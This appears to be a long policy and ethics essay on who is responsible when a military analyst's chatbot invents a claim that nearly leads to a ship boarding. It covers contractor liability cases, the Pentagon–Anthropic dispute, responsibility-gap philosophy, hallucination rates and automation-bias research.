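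In the Belgrade case, the CIA punished those who had supplied the wrong location, but the air force did not punish the crew who had bombed it. This suggests that if the boarding in the ship case had gone ahead and China had demanded an explanation, the analyst would probably have been at greater risk of punishment than the officer who had relied on the report.

These are only four cases, all American and all famous, and their fame probably made payment and discipline more likely. Hathaway and Khan's research draws on more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Khan had obtained for the New York Times. According to the newspaper, those records included fewer than a dozen condolence payments and no finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Personnel files are largely secret, so a quiet reprimand might never become public.

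The four cases also cannot show how the military would treat an error by a chatbot. In those cases people misread a screen, a map, a building and a video, and a superior could ask them what they had seen. People also acted on the error in all four cases, whereas officials stopped the ship operation in time. A near miss leaves no bereaved families and usually leads to no foreign claim, so there is less pressure to punish anyone or to find out what went wrong.

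In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors eventually searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

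## The view that the company behind the model shares responsibility

The analyst, the commander and the Pentagon's leaders all work for the government that bought the chatbot. The company that built it made choices that none of them could make, such as how to train the model and whether its answers would express doubt. Nobody has said publicly whose model the analyst in the ship case used, so it isn't possible to judge a particular company, but the same questions would apply to any company that built it.

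### What the company knows and controls

Before a company releases a model, it typically tests it on thousands of questions and counts the false answers. An analyst sees only the answers to her own questions, and may never find out which were false. The Pentagon can run its own tests, but the company also knows how it trained the model and which faults it tried and failed to remove.

The company usually also decides how answers appear on the screen. It could have the software link each statement to the source passage that supports it and mark any statement without one. These marks would sometimes be wrong, but a mark beside the claim about nuclear components might have led the analyst to recheck the intelligence.

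When the company reduces a fault, every user of the new version benefits, whereas an analyst who learns to check her sources protects only the people who read her reports. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The company is often the one who could have done so when a fault turns up in thousands of offices. It also earns money from those offices and can include the cost of occasional harm in its price. The watchman in the warehouse example gained nothing from the sale of the chatbot and could not protect himself from its errors.

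A company that knows about a serious fault and keeps quiet is the easiest to blame. If a salesman told the Pentagon that a model was reliable enough to write intelligence reports when the company's own tests had shown otherwise, the company would deserve more blame than an analyst who trusted the model. There is no public evidence that this happened in the ship case.

### The company's reply

An AI company usually can't see what people ask its model on a classified network. The company in the ship case may well have learned about the false report from CNN. A company can't correct a fault that nobody reports to it, and a corrected version helps analysts only after the military installs it. Installation can be quick, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprinted New York Times article, cites an official who said the Pentagon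 had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

The company can also say that the customer controls deployment. The company did not set the analyst's deadline or decide that a chatbot's answer could go out as finished intelligence. The customer might also use the same model to summarise meeting minutes, where an invented detail would do little harm.

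The company's terms probably told the customer to check the output. OpenAI's public terms of use, for example, have told users to evaluate answers for accuracy and not to treat them as their only source of truth. But a warning that covers every answer equally doesn't help an analyst find the false one, and she may never have seen the terms, which a contracting officer accepted. A company that sells its model as a way to avoid reading a thousand documents can't reasonably expect users to read them all to check the output.

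These replies defend the company well against blame for the decision to board the ship, but much less well against blame for the false answer itself, because the military can be careless with a tool that the company could also have made better.

### What contracts say about accuracy and use

Little of the text of the military's AI contracts is public. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases by four departments and agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, so the sample predates the Pentagon's latest deals for classified networks.

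None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including lessons about contract terms on testing, so a contracting officer who had found good wording for an accuracy test had no regular way to share it with others. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so.

Officials also told GAO that they buy AI as a service, in which the vendor continues to supply capabilities and outputs. Such a vendor has more opportunity to correct errors than one that delivers a finished product. A contract could define the company's responsibility more clearly by setting a maximum rate of unsupported claims when the model is tested on documents that resemble real intelligence.

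In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Such a clause allows an analyst to use the model for a report on a ship's cargo, but does not guarantee that the report will be true.

The government has some protection against dishonest sellers. The National Law Review warns that contractors risk liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, if they overstate a model's accuracy, fail to disclose known reliability problems, or imply that they have validated a model in settings where they have not. But the Act applies only if the contractor knew a claim was false or was reckless about its truth, so a vendor that was open about hallucination would face little risk of liability. Any money recovered would go mainly to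 the government, not to an injured sailor or watchman.

### Why a victim would struggle to sue

Suppose American troops had boarded the Chinese ship and injured a sailor, who then sued in a US court. The obvious defendant would be the United States, but people can sue the federal government only where Congress has agreed. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for careless acts by officials, but it excludes claims "arising out of" the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war.

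The Ninth Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, applied this exclusion in *Koohi v. United States*, a case brought by relatives of people killed on Iran Air flight 655. It held that the Public Vessels Act, which covers claims involving government ships, contains the same exclusion. The exclusion applies during significant armed conflict even if Congress has not declared war, and even if the military chose its target carelessly. Proving that a chatbot invented the nuclear components would therefore not help the sailor if the court counted the boarding as combatant activity. It probably would, since the term includes acts that are necessary to hostilities and directly connected with them, though he might be able to argue otherwise if a ceasefire was in effect.

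The sailor could sue the AI company instead. A company does not share the government's immunity, but it may be able to use a defence that courts have derived from that immunity.

One version comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, claiming that the escape hatch should have opened inward, not outward as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks such a design claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* explains the Court's reasoning. Congress had protected the government from liability for its own discretionary decisions, and suits against the companies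 that carried them out would have undermined that protection.

This defence is a poor fit for an ordinary commercial chatbot. The Pentagon presumably never specified that the model should guess when its sources lacked the answer, and *Boyle* generally allows suits against companies over stock products. A company would have a much stronger defence if it had built the model to a detailed military design and warned that the model sometimes invented facts.

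The families in *Koohi* had also sued the makers of Aegis, the cruiser's computerised air defence system, over alleged design defects. The Ninth Circuit ruled that federal law blocked this claim too, without deciding whether Aegis was defective. It reasoned that the military owes no duty of reasonable care in wartime encounters to the people it uses force against, and it extended the protection for combat to the companies that supplied the system.

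*Koohi* is the closest precedent for the ship report, because it also involved a weapons crew's mistake and a claim that a computer system was partly to blame. It also protects companies more than *Boyle* does, since an AI company relying on *Koohi* would have to show only that the harm came from an authorised use of force in wartime, not that the government had approved the feature that caused the error.

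### What Hencely v. Fluor changes

On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) to narrow the legal protection for military contractors. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was 20 when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The explosion fractured his skull, killed five people and wounded 17. The bomber was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, and an Army investigation found that Fluor's poor supervision was the main contributing factor in the attack.

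Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's claim because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, rejected that approach. A contractor is protected when the government ordered or authorised the conduct that the victim complains of, but Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. Thomas repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government specifies how much cooling an air conditioner must provide but not how to build it. A state can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature.

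A commercial chatbot looks more like the air conditioner in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which the government orders by what it must do, than the helicopter, whose design the military approved. The Pentagon may order a model that can answer questions about intelligence and still leave the company free to mark unsupported claims. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) says plaintiffs may now be able to proceed by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted. Such a difference would be easier to prove if the contract set an accuracy standard.

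The ruling would probably help an American soldier more than the Chinese sailor. If a member of the boarding party had fallen into the sea on the way to the ship, his case against the company would resemble Hencely's. The sailor, however, would have been injured by troops carrying out orders, and the company could argue that his suit really challenged the military's decision to board. He could answer that he was challenging the model's design. Even then, *Koohi* would favour the company, if it is still good law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) says the *Hencely* decision also overturned tests used by other appeals courts, including the D.C. and Third Circuits, but doesn't discuss *Koohi*.

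Because the injury happened at sea, federal maritime law might apply instead of state law. The Ninth Circuit (2024) confirmed that contractors can use another defence under maritime law, from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). In that case, a contractor building dikes on military orders had washed away part of a landowner's property, but was not liable because it had done what the government asked. The company would have to argue that the Pentagon had asked for the model as it was, including its hallucinations.

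In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the parties might demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath, and that the government might have to invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. These problems would be even worse in the ship case, because the sailor would need the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer and the intercepts, all probably secret. Without them, he could hardly show that the model had invented the components, or answer the company's argument that the real cause was the analyst's failure to check.

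Alito also pointed out that a contractor may have to pay for the military's share of the fault. Under South Carolina law, which might govern Hencely's case, each wrongdoer can owe a victim's full compensation, and the government is immune. Suppose a jury valued an injury at $1 million and found the Pentagon 90 percent to blame and the AI company 10 percent. Under a rule like that, the company could owe the full $1 million. That would be hard on the company, but if it owed only its own share, the victim might receive just $100,000. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could pass a law to either widen the protection for contractors or remove it.

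### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2024, the Pentagon began using Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of models, in connection with military operations, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Pentagon officials told the New York Times that Anthropic had presented them with 25 pages of restrictions, which the two sides reduced to two restrictions over several months. These barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

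On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and that three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. That deadline fell in early September, so some units may still have been using Claude at the time of the near miss.

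Anthropic sued in two courts. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled against it 2–1. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that a judge in a separate case had found that the Pentagon acted illegally against Anthropic for its criticism of AI use. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling in that case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called the government's record "slim" and noted that the ban had covered defense contractors' dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to the military.

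On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

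Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that a senior official publicly stood by the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. Officials said by August that nearly all military systems that once used Claude had switched to other models, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and the Pentagon no longer allows Claude for intelligence analysis. But the National Security Agency may still use Mythos, another Anthropic model, for experimental cyber security work. The Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, then told them a month later to wait.

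Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented the ship report. An analyst asking about a ship's cargo is not conducting mass surveillance of Americans, and people would have carried out the boarding. The dispute was about what the military may do with a model, not how often the model is wrong.

At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify treating Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". That description would also fit other companies' language models. If the Pentagon relies on it to exclude one vendor, it can hardly claim later that it did not expect another vendor's model to hallucinate.

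### Setting limits and removing them

The company behind an AI model is partly responsible for the model's hallucinations, because a hallucination is more like a defect in a weapon than a choice of target. Hegseth defended his position by saying that Raytheon makes missiles but doesn't tell the military how to use them against adversaries. He is right that a company has no general authority to choose a country's targets, but Raytheon would still be partly responsible if a faulty fin sent a missile into a village.

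A company that sets limits on its model may take on more responsibility, because its customers may come to rely on the protection. If soldiers believe that a model will refuse to select targets on its own, the company should make sure that it does, or tell them that it might not. Setting limits also shows that the company foresaw a danger, but beyond that duty, it would be strange to blame it more for warning about the danger than for knowing about it and saying nothing. Doing so would also give every vendor a reason to set no limits at all. Since a company can see little of what happens on a classified network, it can fairly promise only to build the model carefully and be honest about how well the limits work.

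A customer that demands the removal of a limit takes back some responsibility, and the test in *Boyle* is a sensible guide to how much. Suppose the Pentagon ordered a company to remove the marks beside unsupported claims because they slowed analysts down. If the company explained which errors the marks caught and then complied, the Pentagon would bear most of the responsibility for those errors. If the company complied without sharing its test results, the company would still bear a large share. An "any lawful use" clause is much less specific than such an order. It makes the government responsible for choosing to use a model in an autonomous weapon, for example, but it doesn't excuse the company for a false statement about a ship's cargo.

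The company can also refuse to sell, though this may be expensive. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If Anthropic is right, a competitor that gave in to the same pressure deserves somewhat less blame for the uses it allowed. It would still be to blame for hiding known faults, because accepting "any lawful use" doesn't require a company to hide them.

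## The view that nobody can fairly be held responsible

Nearly everyone in the ship case has a partial excuse. The analyst did not build the chatbot, the commander probably did not know that anyone had used one, the Pentagon's leaders presumably never saw the report, and the company had no say in the decision to board. Some philosophers argue that when a machine helps cause harm, all such excuses can be valid at once. They call the result a responsibility gap, because no one meets the conditions for being held responsible.

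### The argument from control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias set out the problem for machines that learn, starting with simpler cases. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have controlled it. Matthias argued that users who learn from an operating manual what a machine will do likewise gain control over it, and so become responsible for what they do with it.

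No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias also pointed out that people cannot look inside a neural network, the type of system behind today's chatbots, to see what information it contains or lacks. An analyst still can't tell, before the model answers, whether it has any facts about a ship's cargo.

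In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and they can't control a machine that makes its own choices. Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to blame the officer who sent the aircraft as the machine makes more of the choices. The officer resembles a gunner, who is held responsible when a shell lands off target, except that a shell does not choose where to land. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

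The combined argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for harm only if that person had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts, including the risk.
2. A learning machine can behave in ways that its makers and users can neither predict nor control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can really punish it.
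4. A learning machine can therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.
5. It is wrong to use a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. It is therefore wrong to send fully autonomous weapons to war.

Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its laws and moral practice to them, so he did not argue for a ban. Sparrow did want to rule out the weapons, but the word "typically" limits his claim. He accepts that nobody can justly be held responsible for some accidents in war, and objects to weapons that make this normal. By that standard, a single error in an intelligence report that was nobody's fault would not count against chatbots, but frequent errors of this kind might.

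The argument depends heavily on how much a person must know to be responsible. A man who drives at night without lights does not know which cyclist he will hit, but he knows enough to deserve the blame. Matthias seems to require more. In a footnote he says that a statistic about how many lifts work well does not help in deciding who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. Yet a known failure rate gives people reason to take precautions. If responsibility required knowing in advance which sentence would be false, almost nobody who used a chatbot could be responsible for its errors, but by the same standard the driver could not be responsible for hitting the cyclist. Many people in the ship case probably knew that chatbots invent things, which is enough if responsibility requires only that general knowledge.

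### The problem of many hands

Large organisations faced a similar difficulty long before they used AI to write reports. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He still thought officials could be held responsible, and wanted to judge them by what each had caused and chosen. He thought that blaming whoever was at the top, or everyone together, distorted the idea of responsibility.

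Small lapses can combine to produce a large failure. Suppose five people handle a report, and each can make an independent check that catches half of all false claims. If all five make the check, about 3 percent of false claims get through. If one busy officer skips it and relies on the other four, the figure rises to about 6 percent, an increase of only three percentage points. But if all five reason like this, every false claim gets through. That is an increase of 97 points, compared with the roughly 16 points we would get by measuring each lapse separately and adding them up.

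The officer's excuse depends on her belief that the others are checking. If she knows that they usually aren't, skipping her own check is a serious lapse, because it would stop half of the false claims. She may also be at fault if she ought to have known. Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions, even without foreseeing who will commit them. Assuming that a colleague has already checked something is surely one of those faults.

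Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused all the environmental damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but much easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, no individual in the ship case can be blamed for almost starting a war, but one person may have issued the nuclear claim without comparing it with the intercepts, and a few officials may have approved the chatbot without a rule for checking its answers.

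Even so, Thompson concedes that fair blame will leave some harm unaccounted for, because a disaster may be worse than all the individual faults put together. He proposes naming particular people who must watch for weaknesses in the organisation and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. That requires an honest account of the past. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed to change.

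### The two conditions in the ship case

The table applies the conditions of control and knowledge to each person who may have contributed to the near miss. Much depends on facts that are not public, such as whether the analyst had any training and whether anyone reviewed the report.

| Person | Control | Knowledge of the risk | Whether the excuse holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Chose the question and passed on the answer | Unknown, though warnings about chatbots were public | Probably not, unless the analyst had neither training nor access to the original intelligence |
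| Reviewer, if there was one | Could probably have held the report back | Depends on whether the draft disclosed AI's role | Yes, if the job was only to check format and secrecy markings |
| Commander of the boarding | Could wait, ask for a check or cancel | Knew that intelligence can be wrong, but probably not that a chatbot was involved | Yes for believing the report at first, but not for boarding without any check on so serious a claim |
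| Pentagon leaders | Chose the tools, the pace and the rules, but not the contents of this report | Had good reason to know that chatbots invent facts | Not for the lack of a common checking standard |
| Company's managers and engineers | Chose how to train the model and display its answers | Probably knew how often it erred in tests, but not that this answer was false | Yes for the planned boarding, but not for faults they hid or could easily have fixed |

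Nobody in the table controlled the whole chain, and nobody is known to have realised that the claim was false until officials examined the intelligence. But several people had enough control and enough warning to be held responsible for their own part. There would be a true responsibility gap only if every excuse held, which would take unusual circumstances.

Suppose the Pentagon had required a second analyst to check every claim that could lead to a boarding. Both analysts read the intercepts, which seem to mention nuclear parts because another AI system has mistranslated a word, an error that no test had revealed. The commander asks for confirmation and receives it. If troops then board the ship and injure a sailor, it would be unfair to punish anyone involved, because they all acted carefully.

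Matthias describes a similar accident without a learning machine. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, so society shares the loss, as it does through taxes and insurance. Taxpayers could also bear the injured sailor's loss if the state that boarded his ship compensated him. But the reported facts of the real case make it harder to say that nobody is to blame, since a look at the underlying intelligence was enough to expose the error.

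### From weapons that act alone to reports that people sign

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about machines that act without a person's approval. The chatbot in the ship case only produced text, and people made every decision that followed. Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve any use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term.

A chatbot also differs from Matthias's lift in that the lift kept learning after it was installed. A company normally finishes training a language model before release, and answering an analyst's question does not retrain it. Tests before release can therefore give a rough idea of how often analysts will get false answers, even though nobody can predict which answers will be false.

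Sparrow does describe one case that resembles the ship report. A fighter pilot's computer interprets radar signals and shows each aircraft as an icon marked friend or foe. Sparrow doubts that the pilot can be responsible if a wrong icon leads to the shooting down of a friendly aircraft. The nuclear claim was a little like that icon, since it gave the commander an interpretation in place of the evidence. But the pilot has only seconds to decide and can't examine the radar data, while the commander had time to have someone look at the intelligence. The commander was worse off in one respect, because the pilot at least knows that a computer drew the icon.

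Matthias doubts that human checking can close the responsibility gap. He gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. An expert could take responsibility by confirming every diagnosis, but if there were enough experts to do that, nobody would need the system. The same problem applies to a tool that summarises thousands of intercepts, if analysts have to check the whole summary. But an analyst can check a single alarming sentence about a ship without rereading everything else.

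Sparrow expects human approval to disappear eventually, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. The Pentagon is already using AI at more of the steps before an attack. Schuler notes that Hegseth's strategy includes AI support for decisions all the way to "kill chain execution". Even where people remain involved, they may do less. Defense One reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using LLMs spend less and less time scrutinising the results.

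The argument for a responsibility gap is therefore more convincing when officers have less chance to check a report. An officer with ten seconds to check it, no access to its source and a hundred more reports waiting is in much the same position as Sparrow's pilot, even though the officer signed the order. Blame would then belong mainly to whoever designed the job that way, since that person had time to think about it.

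### Denying that there is a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard disagrees both with those who want to halt AI because of a responsibility gap and with those who want to bridge the gap, because both groups assume it exists. He sees responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. He also distinguishes several forms of responsibility, and one can apply when another does not. A person might be responsible because an action reflects badly on their character, because they owe others an explanation of their reasons, or because others may fairly sanction them.

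This reply works well for most of the ship case. As in the warehouse raid, a commander can owe an explanation without deserving blame. The officials in charge of the chatbot can owe the armed forces a better checking rule even if none of their individual decisions was reckless. People who look only for a culprit may overlook these duties and decide too early that nobody is responsible.

Tigard's reply is less satisfying when somebody has died. Sparrow argues that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. In the case of the mistranslated intercept, the navy could fully explain what happened and pay compensation, and a bereaved family might still reasonably feel that something was missing. Tigard can narrow the gap by showing that other kinds of responsibility remain, but the family would still have nobody to blame.

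According to a review in Jotwell, the philosopher John Danaher uses the term "accountability gap" for cases where there is nobody to give a public account of the harm. The ship case has such a gap at the moment because the public has no official explanation of how the false report came about, although the near miss did no known physical harm. A machine did not create this gap, and the people who know what happened could close most of it by publishing what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered and who approved the report, with the secret details removed.

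### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that people should accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) quotes their proposal at length. Those who design, develop or deploy the weapon would learn as much as possible about its risks, including the risk of unpredictable behavior. If they went ahead, they would accept moral responsibility for the unpredictable effects too. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit. They would allow it only for non-lethal weapons, and would require an analysis of risks and benefits, regular audits and a way to make amends for mistakes.

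The proposal removes the excuse of ignorance. Suppose that before analysts could use a chatbot for intelligence, a senior officer had to sign a statement accepting that it would sometimes invent facts and that checks might miss some of these inventions. After the ship report, the officer could not complain that nobody had predicted a false claim about nuclear components. The officer did not control what the chatbot wrote, but knowingly took the risk of letting analysts use it.

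Signing to accept responsibility works only if the signer is free to refuse. An analyst who has to click "I accept" before opening a tool that the unit requires has not meaningfully accepted responsibility. The officer who approves the tool is a much better candidate, if refusing would not end the officer's career. A signature might also replace precautions. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for others at fault.

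Chomanski mainly doubts that armed forces would enforce the bargain. He imagines Jay, a senior military official who takes the gambit and loses. Jay's conscience may trouble him, but if nothing else happens to him, the next official has little reason to be more careful. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended punishing nobody, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which criticised a system in which commanders decided whether to prosecute their own troops and investigators relied largely on the soldiers' accounts.

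American commanders do sometimes punish their own people, as they did after the Kunduz hospital attack, so Chomanski is a little too pessimistic. Still, he is right that a signed promise means little if the signer's friends and superiors decide whether to enforce it. An outside body, such as an inspector general, would be better placed to decide.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes be glad of a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option does some serious wrong and whoever decides has to live with it. People can face such a choice themselves, pretend that it isn't tragic, or hand it to someone else, who then bears the burden. He argues that if they hand the choice to a machine, nobody has to bear that burden.

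Intelligence work does involve choices of this kind. If a unit has enough staff to read only half of its urgent intercepts, people may die because of a warning that nobody opened. If software decides the order by a fair rule, no officer has to spend years wondering whether they chose the wrong ones to read. It might be kinder, and no less just, to accept that nobody is to blame for which warning went unread. Someone would still be responsible for the rule and, above all, for the shortage of staff.

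Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the ship report. The analyst asked the chatbot a factual question, what a ship was carrying, and checking the answer would not have wronged anyone. The decision whether to board might have been tragic if the evidence had been strong but uncertain, since a mistake either way could have led to deaths. But the chatbot was not making that decision, and its false claim made the decision harder for the people who were. Leaders also have an interest in describing avoidable errors as tragic, so anyone who uses Danaher's argument should first have to show that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

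## Whether a careful reader could have caught the error

Many of the excuses in the ship case depend on whether a careful reader could have discovered that the nuclear claim was false. The analyst, any reviewer and the staff who planned the boarding bear more of the blame if someone could feasibly have checked the claim. Otherwise, more of it falls on the people who designed the process. The legal duty to verify a target also depends on what is feasible.

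Officials found the error by examining the underlying intelligence, but only when armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. An analyst reading her tenth chatbot answer of the day has less reason to check it against the sources. One successful check is also weak evidence of how often such checks succeed. Tests of models and experiments on people give some idea of how many errors there are and how many of them readers catch.

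### How often models invent facts

Hallucination rates vary by task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on questions about an artificial world that has been described to them. The testers know the right answers because they built the world. This is fairly close to asking a chatbot about a document. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, hallucinated on 5.0 to 8.1 percent of the questions. The older GPT-4o and most models with freely downloadable weights hallucinated on 12.6 to 15.4 percent.

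The averages combine kinds of question with very different error rates. Strong models made almost no mistakes about whether something was present. On questions about causes, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 20.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 25.3 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 hallucinated 9.3 percent of the time overall but 47.4 percent on causes. An analyst who asks whether a manifest lists pumps is asking an easy question, but if she asks what the pumps are for, the model has to infer the answer. The nuclear claim may well have come from a question like that.

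Layout also affects accuracy, which matters here because a ship's manifest is usually a table. When the testers presented the same kind of information as a grid, even strong models did very badly at tracking an object's features from one observation to the next. On counting questions with the grid, the reasoning model o3-mini stayed close to 100 percent accuracy, while GPT models that don't reason step by step fell to between 13 and 25 percent.

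Programmers have a similar problem with invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers five models that each gave about 40,000 answers recommending software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. The share of recommended packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, had a rate of 3.59 percent, so the best rate on this test had not improved in two years.

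The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of package names, but it refused 31.51 percent of the requests. Only 2.15 percent of its answers contained an invented name, the lowest rate of the five models. A vendor could truthfully quote either rate to the Pentagon.

These rates may not carry over to classified work. An intercept can be a roughly translated fragment of conversation, full of slang and code words, and the chatbot in the ship case had to combine such material with public sources. A model also has more room to add or leave out things when it summarizes a thousand intercepts than when it answers a single question. But analysts may ask narrower questions than the testers did, and may notice and discard some false answers. A report with more claims is also more likely to contain a false one. If each claim independently had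 a 5 percent chance of being false, a report with ten claims would have a 40 percent chance of containing at least one false claim.

AI companies may not know their models' error rates in military work either. An Anthropic official quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* said the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling lists of targets. The company learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

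### Whether people notice a wrong answer

Most experiments on automation bias in national security use the same exercise. Participants look at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belongs to their own side or the enemy. They then receive advice that is sometimes wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and can change their answer.

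Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this exercise to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people rely on it more than either ignorance or expertise does.

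In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice from the AI 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians.

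This is encouraging evidence that officers can learn to resist a machine's mistakes, but it has limits. Cadets changed their answers less often whatever advice they received, so part of the difference may be a general reluctance to change their minds. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the trials. That can be just as dangerous, and Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, whose crew dismissed correct information from the ship's computer before shooting down the Iranian airliner. The cadets were students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians had done the exercise three years earlier.

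The exercise also differs from the ship case in that each participant had chosen an answer before the advice arrived and so had something to compare it with. An analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying usually has no answer of her own.

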